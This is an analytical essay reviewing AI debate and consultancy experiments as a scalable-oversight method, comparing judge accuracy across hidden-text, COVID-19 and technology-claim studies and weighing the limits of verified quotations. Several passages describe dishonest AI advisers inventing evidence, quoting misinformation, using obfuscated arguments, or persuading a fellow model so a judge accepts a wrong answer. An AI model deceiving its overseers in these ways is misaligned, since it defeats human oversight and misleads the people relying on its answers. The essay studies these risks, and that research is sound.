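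Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and in each round it chose the most persuasive of four drafts. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. Software searched the hidden text for the debaters' quotations, much as in Khan and colleagues' experiment. The researchers had to rename the tag from "quote" to "passage" because models asked for quotes tended to copy only characters' speech, and often copied nothing from articles without characters.

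With a hidden text, three of the four judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy or when answering alone. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did no better with a debate than alone. So debate can also help when the text isn't fiction. But the two new kinds of text make the task easier, because a model may already know the answer to a question about a Wikipedia article, and the honest debater can quote a finished argument from an expert's explanation.

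Every judge did best when it read the hidden text itself, so a debate is a poor substitute when the judge can read the source.

### When the judge can see everything

In the other six sets, the judge could see everything the debaters could. These sets covered exam questions, common misconceptions, logic puzzles, school mathematics, questions with images, and the GPQA questions without the expert's explanation. The debaters had no quotation tool, and their only advantage was being a more capable model than the judge. They had no advantage when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge.

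The table shows how judges did after a debate compared with answering alone.

| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden (text-only questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with images, and there the difference between debate and answering alone wasn't significant (p = 0.11).

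Debate still beat consultancy when nothing was hidden. (For the image questions, the paper's main text calls this difference significant and its appendix says it isn't.) This is less impressive than it sounds, because a consultant can make a judge worse. Suppose a judge gets 70% of questions right alone. With a consultant, it believes 90% of the honest ones and 60% of the dishonest ones, so its accuracy falls to

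$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.9 + 0.4) = 65\%.$$

If a judge is 70% accurate alone, 65% after consultancy and 70% after debate, debate beats consultancy by five points without improving the judge's accuracy. When the judge can't see the story, its accuracy alone is close to 50%, so almost any genuine evidence helps. This is probably why debate beat consultancy throughout but beat a direct answer mainly where the judge lacked information.

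Kenton and colleagues accept that consultancy is a weak baseline, but they suspect that the comparison with direct answers is unfair to debate. Companies train and test models on answering questions, and a model may have had little practice at judging debates, so training it to judge might change the result.

The link between debaters' persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy was also weaker on questions without a hidden text. The researchers compared five debaters of different strengths. On questions with a hidden text, stronger debaters made the judge somewhat more accurate. On text-only questions with nothing hidden, both the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy varied much less.

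### When the adviser picks its own answer

Kenton and colleagues also looked at what happens when a model argues for the answer it believes. They kept only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro had chosen for itself. For debates, they tracked the debater assigned the model's own choice. The model chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the text-only questions without one, and 71% of the questions with images.

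On hidden texts, judges were more accurate with this kind of consultant than with the matching debate. The consultant was usually right, so an opponent in the debate mostly argued against correct answers. But judges found consultants about equally convincing whether they had chosen correctly or wrongly. In debate, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice, though a little more likely to reject a right one.

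A judge can therefore catch more mistakes and still be less accurate overall. Suppose an opponent lowers accuracy by 5 points when the adviser is right and raises it by 30 when the adviser is wrong. If the adviser is right 88% of the time, the judge loses 4.4 points and gains 3.6. An ordinary user might prefer no opponent. Someone using the verdicts to train the adviser might accept the lower accuracy, because rewarding wrong answers reinforces them.

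### Judges who already have an opinion

Michael and colleagues picked questions on which judges had no view. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead recruited judges for their opinions about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and kept 68. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

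The experiment used 121 factual claims, including one that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then spent three rounds with either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters, whom they could question, before answering again. Each condition had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
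|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues say that it helped mainstream judges more, by 15.2 points against 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy. They differ because mainstream judges became less accurate with a consultant while sceptics became more accurate, and even this contrast between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The paper also gives inconsistent p-values for the sceptics' 4.7 points, with p = 0.2 (not significant) in the text and p < 0.01 in a chart caption.

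The two groups started within about four points of each other, so a judge's general view of the pandemic was a poor predictor of whether they would get a particular claim right. Someone who distrusts masks, for example, can easily accept that cloth ones are worse than surgical ones. A judge's confidence in their first answer is a better measure of how attached they were to it.

Among judges who were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer, 33.3% switched to the right one after a debate and 41.9% after a consultancy, a difference that could easily be chance. Debate did clearly better with judges who were equally confident in the right answer. Only 13.1% of them abandoned it after a debate, compared with 26.7% after a consultancy. In this experiment, the main benefit of adding an opponent was that fewer people were talked out of a correct answer.

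The comparison has a flaw because the debates had more practised and probably more careful judges. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then selected 51 of them for the debates, partly for how thoughtfully they had engaged and how well they had explained themselves. Accuracy before the debates was only 1.8 points higher than before the consultancies, so these judges don't seem to have known much more about the claims, but they may have been better at using an argument.

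### People and models judging unfamiliar science

In the October 2026 paper by Carro and colleagues, the judges had weaker opinions. The team wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies, including supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. They recruited judges so that about half started with a false general belief about the technology. Each judge in the basic debate condition read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

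Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With a consultant, it did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people. With groups that small, the nine-point difference in final accuracy between the groups has a margin of error of about 15 points.

The debate group also started unusually low, and some of its gain may just be a return towards 50%. Two other groups read debates before discussing them. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, though neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy rose in all three groups, so I think a benefit is likely, but 16 points is probably an overestimate.

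The results for model judges were mixed. These are the figures for models that had no instructions to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

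The paper's title says that weaker AI models don't correct their judgements through debate, but GPT-5.2 did, and Claude Sonnet 4's fall in accuracy with debate wasn't significant at the 5% level. Sonnet 4 also got worse with a consultant, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041), so debate itself may not have been the cause. The strongest evidence of harm is for Gemma 3 4B, a small model whose accuracy ended up close to chance.

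Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge missing information, and less when it has to change an existing belief. The facts were probably already in most of these models' training data, which left the debate little to add. The team also told some judges to hold a false belief about the technology. In that condition, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. The team instructed these judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so in some cases they may have kept the false belief only because they were following instructions.

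### Did anyone check the evidence?

In the COVID-19 experiment, nobody appears to have checked the citations. Rahman and colleagues collected the top 15 search results for each claim and had GPT-4o expand the short extracts so the advisers would have enough to cite. They included misinformation pages to support the false side. Judges couldn't see these sources.

The consultants' instructions required the model to put its key evidence between tags labelled "v_evidence", followed by a web address. In the story experiments, software decided whether a quotation counted as verified, but here the model applied the tag itself. One version of the instructions even called for brief points in the model's own words. The matching instructions for model judges defined evidence as verified if it had both the tag and an address. An invented finding would meet that definition if the model tagged it and put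 a real address next to it.

An exact-match search wouldn't have solved the problem, because GPT-4o had written part of the source text. The search could have matched a sentence that was in GPT-4o's expanded extract but not on the original page.

The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment had no source text, and the description of the procedure mentions no check on their claims. One question was about an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey. The true statement said McKinsey expects between 2,000 and 5,000 working quantum computers by 2030, and the false one said it expects the first one by then. A sentence from McKinsey's report would have settled this, but the judge had only the debaters' claims. The researchers note that a debater assigned a false statement has to construct evidence for it.

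No outside expert checked the statements either, so the answer key depends on the team's own reading of its sources.

Both experiments therefore give some evidence about opposing advisers and almost none about verified quotations. People did better with debate anyway, which is mildly encouraging. They may have noticed that one account was more detailed or more coherent. But a debater that was better at inventing details could remove that clue, and without a check the judge would have no warning.

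### Two gains on different scales

Two other 2026 papers report gains that are easy to misread without checking what they are compared against. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The judge sees the whole problem and a proposed solution, and decides whether the solution is correct. In the debate version, a critic first says whether it agrees with the solution. In the baseline, a single adviser defends its own solution, so no model has to argue for an answer it rejects.

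The paper measures judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", F1 combines precision $P$ (how often that verdict is right) with recall $R$ (how many of the cases that deserve it get it):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 80% of solutions are correct and a judge approves all of them, its accuracy is 80%, but its F1 is about 0.89 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.44. Macro-F1 therefore penalises a judge for approving every solution, which is the main danger with a single adviser.

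By this measure, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found gains of 7 to 16 points on three of five pairings of debater and judge, and no effect on the other two. Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique did most of the work. (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues likewise found that cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect.)

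Here a critic can point to a specific case where the solution fails, which serves the same purpose as a verified quotation. If the critic says that a program fails when the input list is empty, the judge can work through that case without checking the whole program. This helps only if the judge does the check, and on the two pairings with no gain, judges checked the solution much less often after a critic had spoken.

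*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* reports that judges were right 62.1% of the time when the advisers cooperated and 49.2% when they debated, an average gain of 12.9 percentage points. The gain was 4.3 points for one pair of advisers and 21.3 for the other. The questions came from three sets of very hard exam questions, and the researchers kept only those on which the two advisers disagreed and one was right. Choosing between the advisers at random would therefore have scored 50%, so debate did no better than chance.

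The judge scored 57.0% when it instead read two independent cases with no discussion, which cuts the advantage of cooperation to about five points. The stronger adviser in each pair would have averaged 64.6% alone.

In the cooperative version, the advisers looked for the point on which they disagreed, could change their minds, and reached agreement at least 96% of the time. The judge then accepted what they had agreed on in at least 99.5% of cases, so the 62.1% mostly measures how often the two adviser models agreed on the right answer.

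That may be useful if both models are trying to be right, as the researchers assume. A dishonest model could persuade the other to agree or refuse to change its own answer, and a judge who accepts almost every agreement wouldn't notice. Debate and verified quotations are for situations in which nobody can assume that both models are trying to be right.

### What can't a quotation settle?

Events in a story happened as narrated, unless the narrator is unreliable. A debater who quotes the line in the lighthouse story about the supply boat filling the tank has therefore proved that it did. If Ines were a real keeper and the line came from her logbook, matching the quotation to the text would show only that she wrote it, because she might have been mistaken or had a reason to lie.

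Now suppose that, according to the harbour master's ledger, no boat came that day. One debater quotes the logbook and the other quotes the ledger. The software marks both quotations as genuine, so the judge has to decide which document to trust. The debaters can quote further evidence about who kept careful records, but someone wrote that evidence too, and the judge has to decide whether to trust it. They can settle the matter only if they reach something that both the judge and the debaters accept, which the story experiments provide from the start.

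The misinformation pages in the COVID-19 experiment show how a dishonest debater could mislead without clipping a sentence or leaving out the next one. It could choose a bad source and quote it fully and accurately, and the quotation would pass even a perfect check.

An opponent also offers less protection when there is too much evidence for it to read. If the evidence is spread over a million documents, the opponent might find a damaging passage only one time in ten. Its silence would then lower the chance that such a passage exists only slightly, for example from 50% to 47%.

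Some knowledge isn't in any document. A doctor who has seen thousands of scans may correctly judge a shadow harmless without being able to point to a sentence that says so. She could quote a textbook's description of harmless shadows, but the dispute would be over whether this shadow fits it. A model's expertise may be similar, since it comes from a huge amount of training text that the model can't reliably cite.

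A judge can reason incorrectly even when it has every relevant fact. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. The puzzles state all their premises, such as "Fae is a cat". In 11 of the 12 debates, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Verified quotations wouldn't have helped, because the judge already had the premises and reasoned incorrectly from them.

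A long calculation has the same problem. Software can confirm that a debater copied line 400 correctly, but not that line 400 is true. Some calculations can be checked better by running them. In the school mathematics questions, the competing answers were short computer programs. The experimenters had found the right one by running them, but the judge could only read them. If the judge had been able to run the programs and had known the right result, it wouldn't have needed a debate. The hard cases are calculations that nobody can rerun, where the judge may also face the long, obfuscated arguments that defeated debaters at OpenAI.

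Kenton and colleagues also read 12 wrong verdicts on questions about common misconceptions. Only one of the questions could not be decided without verified outside information, and a quotation might have helped there. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had chosen a reading that suited its answer. Cross-examination might have helped more than quotation with those six, and the researchers list it as future work.

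They also doubt that a quotation checker is a realistic tool for supervising very capable systems, because the overseers may have read the same documents as the systems and still not know which debater is right.
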